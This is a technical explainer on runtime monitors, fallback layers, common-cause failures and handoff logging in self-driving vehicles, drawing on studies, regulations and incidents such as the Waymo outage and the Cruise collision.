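The monitor removed three quarters of the hazard with little downside when measured by the detector's errors, but when measured by what happened to the car, it prevented half the accidents and reduced driving time by 80 per cent. Part of that loss comes from a rule of the experiment that kept the car stationary for the rest of the run once it had braked, so a single early false alarm eliminated nearly all of a run's driving time. A shuttle that could set off again after a few seconds would lose much less. The estimate of the benefit is also rough, because only 15 per cent of the runs, or about eight, would have ended in an accident without the monitor. Preventing four out of eight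 is compatible with a true rate anywhere between about 16 and 84 per cent.

A false takeover can also reduce safety. Guerin and colleagues tested a monitor for a drone that has to make an emergency landing in a city. The drone's software proposes landing zones, the monitor rejects any that seem to contain a road or building, and if none remain, the drone opens a parachute wherever it is. The monitor removed about 80 per cent of the hazard when each zone was assessed separately, but only about a third when the researchers assessed where the drone would actually have come down, because rejecting a good zone could leave the drone with a worse place to land.

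*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) applies the same measures to a vision system for landing aircraft. Without monitors, the system made errors on about 20 per cent of the test images. Three kinds of monitor together correctly rejected about half of the error sources, at an availability cost of about 0.3. Each added monitor caught errors that the others missed but also raised the availability cost. An extra monitor should therefore be judged on both the errors it catches and the availability cost it adds.

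### When the primary layer improves

A monitor's coverage depends on the layer it watches. Popov and Strigini explain why with a program that calculates sines and a checker that rejects any result above 1. If a faulty program returns 1.2 where the answer should be 0.5, the checker catches it every time, so its coverage is 100 per cent. The same checker has zero coverage with another faulty program that returns 0.3 for the same input, because it never rejects that result.

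Terrosi and colleagues looked for this effect by training a neural network to drive in the CARLA simulator and saving five versions of it as training progressed. They paired each version with the same monitor, which used lidar and no machine learning to track obstacles and brake in an emergency. Each version drove the same 2,400 scenarios, covering every combination of 150 trips, four levels of traffic and four random variations.

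To measure coverage, the researchers recorded each drive without the monitor. They then replayed every drive that had ended in a crash and let the monitor brake only in the last two seconds before the impact. They set this limit because an early false alarm could otherwise have slowed the car enough that it never met the hazard.

The second and fifth versions were generally the two safest without the monitor. The table shows how the figures changed from the second to the fifth.

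| Traffic | Crashes per km without the monitor | Coverage | Crashes per km with the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0.50 → 0.29 | 76% → 57% | 0.120 → 0.125 |
| Twice the pedestrians | 0.48 → 0.32 | 73% → 54% | 0.130 → 0.147 |
| Twice the vehicles | 0.69 → 0.51 | 75% → 60% | 0.173 → 0.204 |
| Twice of both | 0.74 → 0.55 | 74% → 60% | 0.192 → 0.220 |

At every level of traffic, the later version crashed less often than the earlier one when driving alone, but more often when both had the monitor. With twice the normal number of vehicles, the fifth version crashed 26 per cent less often than the second without the monitor and 18 per cent more often with it. The difference in normal traffic is small enough to be chance, and the researchers give no confidence intervals, but the pattern is the same in all four rows. Using the monitor's coverage measured with the second version to predict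 the fifth version's average crash rate would have underestimated it by 39 per cent.

The researchers' explanation is that the network had learned to handle many of the situations in which the monitor used to help, and a larger share of the remaining crashes were of kinds the monitor could not prevent. This is another case of the fault-mix problem, but here the primary layer's training changed the mix.

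Coverage can fall without the shuttle becoming more dangerous. Suppose that in a year of simulated driving the old software fails 100 times. In 80 cases it overlooks a parked vehicle, which the monitor always catches, and in 20 it misjudges a cyclist, which the monitor never catches. An update cuts the parked-vehicle failures to 10 and leaves the cyclist failures unchanged. Coverage drops from 80 to 33 per cent, but the shuttle still has 20 collisions. It becomes more dangerous only if the update also makes the cyclist failures more common. After an update, the hospital should compare the rate of uncaught failures as well as the coverage.

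Terrosi and colleagues present their result as proof that the effect can happen and make no claim about how common it is. Their car drove poorly even at its best, crashing about once every 3.5 kilometres without the monitor. They followed one network through one course of training. Under their method, the monitor also could not cause a crash, for example by braking hard in front of a following car. The experiment therefore leaves out another way in which a riskier driving network and an oversensitive monitor could make each other worse.

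They conclude that developers need to reassess the whole system each time the learned part changes. Rerunning the old fault injection campaign may not be enough. If the shuttle's testers overwrite the planned path with the same dangerous paths as before, the monitor will get the same score, because the new software had no part in producing those paths. The testers also need to let the new version drive, collect the failures it produces on its own, and check whether the monitor catches them.

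Collecting natural failures gets harder as the software improves. Terrosi and colleagues could collect crashes quickly because their car drove so badly. With a primary layer that fails once in 10,000 hours, collecting 299 natural failures would take about three million hours, as long as it would take to demonstrate the accident rate directly. Searching for difficult scenarios in simulation can shorten this considerably, but it changes the mix of failures, so the testers would again have to estimate how often each kind occurs in service.

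## Why do layers fail together?

Layers can fail together when a single cause, such as fog, a drop in voltage or a wrong map, affects more than one of them. A fault injection test can miss this if the fault reaches only one layer. When a tester cuts power only to a hospital shuttle's driving computer, the monitor and the fallback layer still work, so the test shows how the fallback layer performs when the rest of the shuttle is healthy. When the driving computer fails with passengers aboard, the cause may have affected the other layers too.

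In a common-cause failure, two or more layers fail from one shared cause. A campaign that disables one layer at a time can't produce this kind of failure, so anyone who uses its coverage figure in a safety claim is assuming that the layers fail independently. Independence here means that one layer's failure doesn't make another's more likely.

### What the layers share

Even a shuttle with three separate computers has many ways to lose more than one layer at once.

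| Shared item | How one fault could affect several layers |
|---|---|
| Sensors | Mud on the lidar hides a van from both the driving computer and the monitor |
| Power | A failing battery shuts down every computer |
| Clock | A clock that jumps backwards makes old messages look fresh to every layer |
| Map | An outdated map leads both the planned route and the emergency stop into a building site |
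| Training data | Two learned obstacle detectors have never seen a mobility scooter |
| Specification | Every team worked from a document that forgot about reversing ambulances |
| Remote staff | One incident makes every shuttle in the fleet ask for help at the same moment |

Separate hardware prevents only some shared failures. BMW's separate channels can keep a computer crash in one from affecting the other, but both could still contain the same mistake from the requirements. Running identical software in both channels is even riskier, as the loss of the first Ariane 5 rocket showed in 1996.

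### What one per cent does

Suppose a primary layer fails once in 10,000 cases and its backup once in a million. If they fail independently, both fail in the same case once in 10 billion. Now suppose that a share $s$ of the primary layer's failures also disables the backup. If $p$ is the primary layer's failure probability and $q$ is the backup's failure probability from all other causes, the probability that both fail is

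$$p\,[\,s + (1-s)\,q\,].$$

| Share of primary failures that also disable the backup | Both layers fail |
|---|---|
| None | Once in 10 billion cases |
| 0.01% | Once in 100 million |
| 1% | Once in a million |
| 10% | Once in 100,000 |

If one in a hundred primary failures has a cause that also disables the backup, the two layers are 10,000 times as likely to fail together as they would be if their failures were independent. A more reliable backup hardly reduces this risk, as is also true when coverage is poor.

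Testing the backup alone would probably not reveal the problem either. With a 1 per cent share, the shared cause raises the backup's failure rate from about one per million cases to about two. A tester would need several million cases to tell these rates apart, and even the higher rate would look excellent. The extra failures are harmful because each one coincides with a failure of the primary layer.

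### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

One possible remedy is to develop the layers separately. In the 1970s and 1980s, researchers proposed N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program without talking to one another and a voter picks the majority answer. Its appeal rested largely on the assumption that separately written programs fail independently. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested that assumption statistically.

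Students at the University of Virginia and the University of California, Irvine wrote 27 programs from one specification. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. After each program passed 200 acceptance tests, the researchers ran all 27 programs on the same million random inputs and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

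Six of the programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1 per cent of the inputs. If the programs had failed independently at their individual rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs. They failed together on 1,255, including two on which eight programs failed.

Failures in separately written programs could be strongly linked. A program from Virginia failed on 323 inputs, and a program from Irvine, on the other side of the country, failed on all of them. If their failures had been independent, the expected overlap would have been about 0.3 inputs. Some of the mistakes behind such results were easy to understand. For example, a program can check whether three points lie on a line by testing whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case.

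Knight and Leveson limited their conclusion to this one problem. The programs were at most about 1,000 lines long, and most of the students had little professional experience. They did not claim that writing several versions is useless. In a later article, they give an average failure rate of 0.0007 for a single program and 0.00004 for three programs combined by voting, so voting cut failures by a factor of about 17. Based on the programs' individual failure rates, it would have cut them by a factor of roughly 600 if the programs had failed independently.

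Knight and Leveson wrote *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* about five years after they first presented the experiment. Their main critic was Algirdas Avižienis, first author on the standard definitions of fault, error and failure. He and his former students argued that the experiment measured a casual classroom process, and that a rigorous one would have removed most of the faults before the programs were accepted. In their own experiment with six programs, they had found very few identical faults.

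Knight and Leveson reply that counting identical faults is the wrong test, because a voter receives only the programs' outputs. In their experiment, seemingly unrelated faults in different parts of two programs could make both fail on the same input. They found no sign that the critics had tested whether failures coincided. They also cite a NASA-led experiment with 20 programs, which used a development method close to the critics' own and also rejected independence. This is one side's account of a bitter dispute, but the NASA result is hard to reconcile with the claim that more disciplined development alone makes failures independent.

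### Inputs that are hard for everyone

When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem had given them most trouble, the answers were surprisingly similar. Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had published a mathematical explanation of how this leads to joint failures in 1985. They gave each input $x$ a difficulty $\theta(x)$, the probability that a program fails on it if we pick the program at random from all those that teams might write. Two programs written separately then both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over all inputs, the probability of a joint failure is

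$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \mathrm{Var}(\theta).$$

If failures were independent, the probability of a joint failure would be $(E[\theta])^2$. The actual probability is higher by the variance of $\theta$, which is zero only if every input is equally hard. Uneven difficulty therefore makes joint failures more common, even if the teams share no textbook or teacher.

Suppose 1 per cent of road scenes are hard, and obstacle detectors fail only on those scenes, each with an independent 10 per cent chance. A single detector then fails on one scene in 1,000. If failures were independent across all scenes, two detectors would fail together on one scene in a million, but they fail together on one in 10,000 because the same scenes are hard for both.

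Redundancy became a trusted way to improve reliability in hardware, where parts wear out at different times. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* cautions that software does not automatically gain the same benefit. A worn bearing in one motor doesn't make another motor's bearing wear faster, but every program that encounters a confusing junction faces the same difficulty.

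If two layers work in different ways, each has its own difficulty function in the formula, and the excess of joint failures over what independence would predict depends on whether the same inputs are hard for both. Darkness is hard for a camera but not for lidar, which supplies its own light, while dense fog is hard for both. A shuttle designer therefore gains more from a monitor with a different kind of sensor than from a second team writing another camera program, although the gain may disappear in fog.

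### Four architectures with common causes

The arrangement of the layers also affects what happens when several of them fail. *Model-based dependability assessment of fault-tolerant architectures for autonomous driving systems* (Drago, Bondavalli and colleagues, 2026) models four designs for a car that drives itself on motorways without supervision. In one, three channels vote. The other three have a primary layer and a fallback layer but arrange the checking differently. The layer-wise design gives each layer its own monitor, while the channel-wise design uses one monitor to check both. In AD-EYE, a monitor limits what the primary layer may do, but nothing checks the fallback layer's plans.

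The researchers assumed that every complex component, such as a planner or a monitor, fails once in 100,000 hours and the simple switches once in a million. In the main comparison, 12.5 per cent of the complex components' failure rate came from common causes, and 30 per cent of failures were erratic. When no layer could drive, the car followed stored braking commands and stopped safely 85 per cent of the time.

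| Design | Safety over 35,000 hours | Chance that the car's service eventually ends in a safe stop |
|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise | Highest | Similar to voting with rare disagreements |
| Channel-wise | Next highest by the end | Second highest |
| AD-EYE | Lower | Highest |
| Voting | Close to channel-wise if healthy channels rarely disagree, lowest if they often do | Lower if healthy channels rarely disagree |

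The two rankings differ because the designs react differently to a first failure. A car with the channel-wise design stops as soon as any major part fails, while one with the layer-wise design can keep driving on its primary layer after losing its fallback. The layer-wise car therefore stays in service longer but may have no fallback when the next failure occurs. At the assumed rate, a component has about a 30 per cent chance of failing within 35,000 hours, which leaves limited time for failures to accumulate. They do accumulate in the long-run calculation, because every car drives until it can no longer continue.

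The model doesn't include repairs, so its long-run ranking is a poor guide for a shuttle that returns to a depot every night. If the depot reliably finds and replaces a failed fallback, the main weakness of the layer-wise design largely disappears, but it remains if the fallback can fail unnoticed. In the model, for example, the AD-EYE car runs longer on average as erratic failures become more common, partly because nothing detects a faulty fallback layer and the car keeps driving.

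Drago and colleagues also varied the common-cause share between 5 per cent and 15 or 20 per cent (the paper gives both figures for the upper end). This barely changed the proportion of safe endings, which seems to contradict the arithmetic about the shared 1 per cent. Part of the reason is probably how the model treats the last line of defence. It assumes that common causes never affect the simple switches and that the stored braking commands work 85 per cent of the time, whatever has failed. These assumptions rule out a dead battery that also disables the switches and the brakes.

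The model also leaves out failure detection time, recovery, and the ageing of parts. It uses the same failure rate for similar components in every design. The researchers describe their parameter values as preliminary estimates agreed with an industry working group, and they did not check the results against real vehicles. The comparison helps explain why a design does well or badly, but a manufacturer can't use it to decide which one to buy.

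### May the monitor use the primary layer's data?

Engineers sometimes add a shared dependency on purpose. The shuttle's monitor would cause fewer false takeovers if it could use the driving computer's lane markings, but a fault in those markings could then mislead both layers. According to Bansal and colleagues, safety standards for cars and aircraft forbid a safety layer from using information from learned software that nobody can verify. They argue that some sharing is safe and try to prove which kinds are.

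Their proof treats the driving software as a diagram with an arrow from each function to every function that depends on it. Faults can spread along the arrows. The safety layer guards against failures in one function, obstacle detection, and the position of any other function in the diagram determines whether the safety layer may use its output:

- **Independent functions.** No chain of arrows leads from the function to obstacle detection or back. The safety layer may use its output. Lane detection is the researchers' example.
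- **Upstream functions.** Obstacle detection depends on the function, as it might on a program that cleans up camera images. The safety layer may not use its output, because a single fault could then defeat both obstacle detection and the layer that guards it.
- **Downstream functions.** The function depends on obstacle detection, as a path planner does. Feeding its output to the safety layer could create a loop, which the proof can't handle, so the researchers exclude it.

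For lane data, they prove that the car stays safe if obstacle detection fails and lane detection works. They also compare the designs when both have failed. Let $f_L$ be the probability that the lane fault directly makes the car unsafe, and $f_O$ the probability that the missed obstacle makes it unsafe if nothing intervenes. Let $f_S$ be the probability that the lane fault corrupts the safety layer's decision. The last column uses the invented values $f_L = 0.2$, $f_O = 0.9$ and $f_S = 0.5$.

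| Design | Probability of an unsafe outcome when both have failed | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No safety layer | $f_L + f_O - f_L f_O$ | 0.92 |
| Safety layer that uses lane data | $f_L + f_O f_S - f_L f_O f_S$ | 0.56 |
| Safety layer without lane data | $f_L$ | 0.20 |

The formula does not keep the extra risk from sharing small, and in the example, sharing nearly triples the risk. The researchers call the extra risk marginal and note that neither safety layer guarantees anything when both functions fail.

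How often the two functions fail together therefore matters a lot. In the diagram, lane detection and obstacle detection count as independent because neither uses the other's output, but both use the same sensor data, and in the researchers' simulation a single learned model performed both tasks. Suppose low sun hides the van from the shuttle's driving computer and also shifts where the lane markings are detected, so that the van seems to stand in the next lane. A monitor that trusts the markings might only release the throttle, whereas one without lane data would brake.

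Bansal and colleagues reply that a car with faulty lane detection is dangerous anyway, like one with faulty brakes, and that every such design must assume some parts work. This is reasonable for a car that would leave its lane, but less so for one that would have stayed in its lane and braked. Their experiment could not resolve this because they assumed correct lane markings throughout. Before connecting the two layers, a designer should find out how often lane and obstacle detection fail in the same scene.

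### The San Francisco power cut

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electricity substation cut power to about 30 per cent of San Francisco, and traffic lights went dark across the city. Waymo had designed its robotaxis to treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark lights that day, but they sometimes sent a request for confirmation first. Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) explains that human "fleet response" agents answer these requests. So many cars sent requests at once that a backlog built up, and the delayed answers added to the congestion.

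As a result, more than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark junctions or in traffic lanes, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's summary of a city hearing in March 2026. In at least 63 cases, someone had to retrieve a car by hand. At least three cars hindered emergency services, and one ambulance was delayed by 40 minutes. Waymo eventually suspended its service.

The cars relied on the same agents for help, and the power cut made them all need it at the same time. These accounts do not mention a broken part in any car. A test with one car, one dark traffic light and one attentive agent would have gone well.

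Waymo declined to tell the hearing how many remote operators it has per car, so this example of how such a backlog can develop uses invented figures. Suppose 20 agents serve 1,000 cars and each answer takes 30 seconds, so the agents can handle 40 requests a minute. On a normal day, each car asks once every two hours, which makes about eight requests a minute. In a power cut, each car asks after every ten minutes of driving, which makes 100 requests a minute at first. The queue grows until only 400 cars are moving, because they make just 40 requests a minute. The other 600 stand still for about 15 minutes each, waiting for an answer.

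Stationary cars can also block one another. Stanford CIS, a centre for law and technology, points out that this happened with some robotaxis, so clearing the street could require freeing the cars in a particular order. That may be difficult if remote staff handle each car separately.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about regional power cuts so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. The cars should then send fewer requests when staff are most likely to be overwhelmed. But this also gives every car another shared input, so a wrong outage report could affect the whole fleet at once. Waymo's testers could check this by sending a false report to a simulated fleet.

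### Testing for shared causes

Tests for common causes start with a list of anything that could make supposedly separate parts fail together. Engineers compile this list through dependent failure analysis, which Part 9 of ISO 26262 covers. Spotorno and colleagues suggest examining sensors, preprocessing, hardware, data and tools, and they warn that dividing a system into modules does not show that the modules are independent. For each item, engineers can remove the dependency, add protection against the item's failure, or show by argument or test that the system can tolerate the failure.

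Knight and Leveson noted in 1986 that hardware designers already searched systematically for common failure modes instead of relying on chance to make separate designs differ. The search was justified because a single vibration had recently brought down an aircraft by affecting all three parts of a triple-redundant system.

A tester can then inject faults into the shared items. For the shuttle, the tester could alter the lidar data before it splits between the driving computer and the monitor, move a lane in the map that both layers use, or lower the supply voltage to every computer. The useful result is the share of runs in which the monitor or the fallback layer fails along with the primary layer. If mud on the lidar hides the van from both the driving computer and the monitor, a single run shows that the two are not independent, even if each passed hundreds of tests in which the other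 failed.

Injecting faults in pairs tests what remains after two layers have failed. The shuttle's testers might disable the driving computer and the fallback computer together and check whether stored braking commands still stop the vehicle. Testing every pair would take too long, so the dependent failure analysis helps them choose pairs that could share a cause. If the fallback's brake cable comes loose weeks before the driving computer fails, the shuttle has time to report the loose cable, but a test that injects both faults in the same second would not show whether it does. Paired tests also don't measure how often double failures will occur.

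To estimate that, testers can copy Knight and Leveson's method and give both layers the same difficult inputs without injecting faults. Suppose they replay 10,000 recorded scenes, and the driving computer misses an obstacle in 100 of them and the monitor in 50. If the misses were independent, both layers would probably fail together in at most one scene. If they fail together in 20, the monitor misses 20 per cent of the driving computer's failures, although it misses an obstacle in only half a per cent of all scenes. As with coverage, to support a claim that the monitor misses less than 1 per cent of the driving computer's failures, testers would need 299 independent failures, all caught by the monitor.

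A fleet needs its own version of these tests. The hospital could simulate all its shuttles at once, switch off every traffic light on their routes, and allow only as many remote staff as work on a Saturday before Christmas.

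## What can a handoff log prove?

To calculate coverage, detection times or false takeovers, a tester has to know which layer had control at each moment. She can observe this directly in a simulator, but on a real vehicle she usually relies on the handoff log, a time-stamped record of which layer held control, when control changed and why. Accident investigators, who can't rerun the event, also rely on this log.

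A useful log entry records the time, the layer that had control, the layer that took it, the trigger, the evidence for the trigger, the software versions and the result. The versions matter because a change to the primary layer's software can change a monitor's coverage. Without the evidence, nobody can tell a justified handoff from a false takeover, but designers may leave it out because it takes up the most storage.

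A handoff log can accurately record what triggered a shutdown without showing whether the trigger was a real fault. In October 2021, a Pony.ai test car in California hit a road divider and a traffic sign within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026) quotes the explanation that emerged from a federal investigation. A diagnostic function could mistake a harmless rounding difference for a mismatch in the car's position, and this kind of error had switched the system off. A log entry reading "position mismatch" would have recorded the trigger accurately, but a reader would have needed the two position values to see that the mismatch was trivial.

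### One handoff, read by an auditor

Suppose the hospital shuttle is travelling at 20 km/h when its driving computer plans a path through a parked van. The monitor and the fallback computer each write their own log entries, and a program merges them in chronological order.

| Time | Written by | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 14:07:30.950 | Fallback, version 2.3 | Took control from primary layer on monitor request 412. Full braking. |
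| 14:07:31.000 | Monitor, version 5.1 | Planned path crosses lidar object 12.0 m ahead. Reading 1 of 4. |
| 14:07:31.300 | Monitor, version 5.1 | Reading 4 of 4 agrees, object 10.3 m ahead. Sent request 412: take control. |
| 14:07:32.540 | Fallback, version 2.3 | Vehicle stopped. |
| 14:07:32.940 | Monitor, version 5.1 | Vehicle stopped, object 5.1 m ahead. |

According to the time stamps, the fallback layer took control 350 ms before the monitor requested the handoff, and even before the monitor recorded its first suspicious reading. An auditor who trusted the clocks might conclude that the fallback layer had braked for no reason.

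The request number rules this out, because the fallback layer could not have acted on request 412 before the monitor sent it. The auditor therefore suspects the clocks. Both computers recorded when the shuttle stopped, and their times differ by 400 ms. If the fallback computer's clock was slow by that amount throughout, the fallback layer really took control at 14:07:31.350, 50 ms after the request. The distances agree with this. From the first reading, the shuttle would have travelled about 1.9 m before the handoff and 5 m while stopping, leaving it 5.1 m from the van.

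This clock error is easy to find because it produces an impossible order of events. It would be harder to notice if an overloaded network made the switch take 450 ms. With the same slow clock, the log would show a normal 50 ms handoff, even though the shuttle had travelled an extra 2.2 m before the fallback layer took over. To guard against this, engineers can synchronise the clocks, log the measured difference between them, and number the messages so that the order of events doesn't depend on time stamps alone.

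The log also doesn't give the version of the driving computer's software, which is the software that failed. It identifies the obstacle only as a lidar object, so the auditor would need the lidar data or a camera image to rule out a cloud of steam.

### Testing the log with known failures

After an accident, the log may be the main evidence of what failed. In a fault injection campaign, the tester knows what failed and when because she injected the fault, so she can test the log along with the layers.

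The tester also needs a separate record of whether each handoff took place, since an injected failure doesn't always lead to one. In the shuttle, she could attach a recorder to the brake controller to capture which computer's commands it carries out. Before starting, she decides what a correct entry must contain, such as the right layers, the right trigger and a time within 20 ms of the actual handoff. The right trigger is what the monitor detected, which may differ from the fault she injected. If she freezes a camera image and the monitor detects a path through a van, the correct trigger is "path crosses object".

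Suppose she injects 200 failures that should each lead to a handoff, with these results:

| | Handoff took place | No handoff |
|---|---|---|
| Correct entry | 171 | – |
| Entry with the wrong trigger or time | 5 | – |
| Entry for a handoff that never happened | – | 10 |
| No entry | 4 | 10 |
| Total | 180 | 20 |

Two figures summarise the log's reliability. The first is the share of real handoffs that it recorded correctly:

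$$\frac{171}{180} = 95\%.$$

The second is the share of its handoff entries that have no real event behind them:

$$\frac{10}{171 + 5 + 10} \approx 5.4\%.$$

The ten false entries would probably worry the hospital most. They could arise if the monitor writes "fallback in control" when it sends the request, without waiting for the fallback computer to respond. If that computer never started, the log would show a successful handoff while the shuttle drove on. Counting log entries would give 186 handoffs in the 200 runs, or 93 per cent, when the true figure was 90 per cent. The fix is to record the request and the completed handoff as separate events, and to have the brake controller confirm the handoff.

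The tester should also check logs from fault-free runs, because they too can contain handoffs that never happened. She should check apparently successful runs as well as suspicious ones, because wrongly ordered entries like those in the LAAS rover tests can hide a failure as easily as suggest one.

### Lost logs and unreliable authors

A layer's failure can destroy entries in its own log. Computers often hold recent entries in memory and write them to storage in batches, so a power cut can erase the last few seconds, which an investigator most needs. The tester has to cut the power to find out which entries survive a power failure. Stopping only the program is a weaker test because the operating system keeps running and may still save entries that the program has already passed to it.

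One remedy is to send each entry immediately to a separate recorder with its own battery. That recorder should also receive a routine entry every second or so, and all entries should carry consecutive numbers. Otherwise, an empty stretch of log could mean either that nothing happened or that logging had stopped.

A log that survives may still reflect the failed layer's mistakes. If the driving computer leaves the van off its list of obstacles, its log will show a clear road, even though it accurately records the computer's internal state. Similarly, if the monitor is at fault, its log will contain an apparently good reason for every false takeover. The separate recorder should therefore store the raw sensor data and the commands that reached the brakes, as well as each layer's record of its own decisions. Software agents that write their own activity records raise the same problem.

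### What a hash chain protects

An investigator may also suspect that someone changed the log afterwards. A hash chain makes such changes detectable. A hash function turns any piece of data into a short string, and with a good function nobody can feasibly find different data that gives the same string. For each entry $e_i$, the recorder calculates

$$h_i = H(h_{i-1}, e_i),$$

where $H$ is the hash function and $h_{i-1}$ is the previous entry's hash. Changing entry 40 changes its hash, which then no longer matches the one used for entry 41, and so on to the end of the log.

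Someone with full access to the recorder could change entry 40 and recalculate every later hash. To make such a change detectable, the shuttle could send its latest hash to an outside computer every minute. The altered log's hashes would then not match those already sent. Entries written since the last transmission would still be unprotected, so someone who reached the recorder within that minute could delete them.

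The chain protects an entry only from the moment the recorder adds it. If the fallback computer's clock is 400 ms slow, or the monitor records a handoff that never happened, the chain preserves the error. An unbroken chain shows an auditor that the entries are the original ones, but she still needs the tester's two figures to judge how far to believe them.

### Recorders in drones and cars

ArduPilot, an open-source autopilot for drones and other vehicles, logs every change of flight mode with a code for the reason. The codes distinguish, for example, a pilot's command from a lost radio link, a low battery or a crossed boundary. Other entries in the log record measurements such as battery voltage, so a reader can often check the recorded reason against them.

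UN Regulation 157 requires a similar record for cars. It covers systems that keep a car in its lane without the driver's constant supervision, and it has been in force since 22 January 2021 (United Nations, 2020). UNECE, the UN commission responsible for these rules, limited the systems to roads with a physical barrier between opposing lanes of traffic and no pedestrians or cyclists. The original text also capped their speed at 60 km/h.

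The required recorder, a data storage system for automated driving (DSSAD), must log when the system is switched on or off, when it asks the driver to take over, and when it starts an emergency or minimal risk manoeuvre. Where relevant it must also log the reason, and the record must make the software version identifiable. The time stamps need to be accurate only to within one second, but the shuttle's entire handoff, from the first suspicious reading to the fallback layer taking control, lasted 350 ms. The regulation requires entries with the same time stamp to show their order, so an investigator could establish what happened first but not whether the handoff met a 200 ms deadline.

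This fits the recorder's main purpose, which is to monitor overall safety and identify when the automated system was in control, according to UN meeting notes republished by GlobalAutoRegs, a site that tracks vehicle regulations. The experts agreed that the data could also help settle liability, but that this was not the primary goal.

On 24 June 2026, UNECE's vehicle forum adopted a much broader rule for fully driverless systems (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The rule, UN Regulation 185, covers passenger and goods vehicles of every size class (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). It relies more on the manufacturer's safety case and on monitoring vehicles in service than on fixed pass-or-fail tests, so the quality of the records matters more. Experts were still amending its data recording and fallback requirements shortly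 before the vote (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026).

Under the guidance on the new rules in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, investigators should be able to retrieve the data through an interface that follows a public standard. The vehicle's display should also show when a driving feature was activated or deactivated, though data protection rules may restrict access to the exact times. Regulation 157 entered into force about seven months after its adoption. If Regulation 185 takes as long, it will apply from about January 2027, so it had probably not taken effect by October 2026.

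### California's disengagement reports

California has collected records of handoffs to humans for longer than the UN has. From 2014, it required companies testing automated cars there to report their "disengagements" every year. A disengagement was a switch out of automated mode because the technology had failed or the test driver needed to take over for safety.

These reports are poorly suited to ranking companies by miles per disengagement. A company that tells its drivers to take over at the slightest doubt will report more disengagements than one that tells them to wait, and motorway miles are easier than city ones. In *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026), the state's Department of Motor Vehicles cautions that it did not design the reports for comparing companies. The reports also left out private roads, simulation and all driving under a commercial deployment permit.

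The department has now dropped them. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* gives as its grounds that the reports mixed real failures with precautionary and routine interventions and "did not provide meaningful safety insights". The replacement rules, which the state approved on 28 April 2026 according to California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require several separate reports. For vehicles under test, California DMV's *Article 3.7. Testing of Autonomous Vehicles* requires these every month, along with mileage and collision reports:

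| Report | What counts |
|---|---|
| System failure | A test driver takes over because a malfunction prevents the system from driving reliably |
| Immobilisation | A driverless vehicle stops in a traffic lane and a person has to drive or retrieve it |
| Hard braking | The vehicle slows by at least 3 m/s, braking at more than 5 m/s² for at least half a second, where the speed limit is 35 mph (56 km/h) or more |

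The duty to file these three reports begins 120 days after the regulations take effect. If they took effect on the day of approval, the duty began on 26 August 2026.

The new reports contain more detail about each event. A system failure report must give the time, the location to four decimal places of a degree, and an explanation of the cause that a non-technical reader can understand. Companies must report every system failure, even if their simulations predict that it would have ended harmlessly.

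But the reports don't form a handoff log for a layered vehicle. Suppose the shuttle's fallback layer stops it safely on a 20 km/h campus road, the driving computer restarts, and the shuttle continues. Even if the road counted as public, the event would appear in none of the three reports, because no test driver took over, nobody had to retrieve the shuttle, and the speed limit was too low for a braking report. The faster shuttle on the main road, braking at 6 m/s², would have produced a braking report.

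The narrower definition can also leave failures unreported. When a test driver grabs the wheel because the car has not reacted to a van, that takeover may be the only sign of an erratic failure that the monitor missed. Under the old rules, the company had to report the takeover if it was needed for safety. Under the new ones, the company could argue that nothing had malfunctioned because the recogniser was working as designed. The department could disagree, since the definition of a system failure includes degraded performance, but the company makes the first judgement.

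### The Cruise collision

On 2 October 2023, a driverless taxi operated by Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary, ran over a pedestrian in San Francisco and dragged her along the road. Cruise hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to review its conduct and the engineering firm Exponent to find the technical causes. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines the two firms' reports into a single timeline.

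The taxi and a human-driven Nissan had been waiting side by side at a red light. After the light turned green, a woman began to cross on the far side of the junction, against the pedestrian signal. Times in the table are measured from the moment the taxi hit her.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| −7.9 s | She steps onto the crossing. The taxi predicts that she will clear its lane and keeps accelerating. |
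| −4.7 s | She stops in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocks her way. |
| −2.9 s | The Nissan hits her at 35 km/h. |
| −2.0 s | The taxi stops tracking her reliably. |
| −0.8 s | She lands in the taxi's lane, about 6.5 m ahead. Braking now would have avoided her. |
| −0.25 s | The taxi commands braking and steering. |
| 0 s | The taxi hits her at 30 km/h and classifies the collision as a side impact. |
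| 0.2 s | Its left front wheel runs over her. |
| 1.8 s | The taxi stops, then starts to pull over about a twentieth of a second later. |
| 5.8 s | Wheel slip makes it enter a degraded mode and slow down. |
| 8.8 s | It stops for good, about 6 m further on, with a tyre on her leg. |

She survived with severe injuries. Pulling over was the taxi's minimal risk manoeuvre. Cruise said in its statement on the findings that the taxi would have made an emergency stop and stayed put if it had not classified the collision as a side impact. A map error contributed, because the taxi did not detect that it was already in the outermost lane.

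Exponent identified no hardware or software failure. The taxi misclassified the collision as a side impact, then carried out the manoeuvre its design prescribed for one. It finished in what California's rules define as a minimal risk condition, a stable stop intended to reduce the risk of a crash. Koopman points out that, despite the name, such a condition does not guarantee minimal risk.

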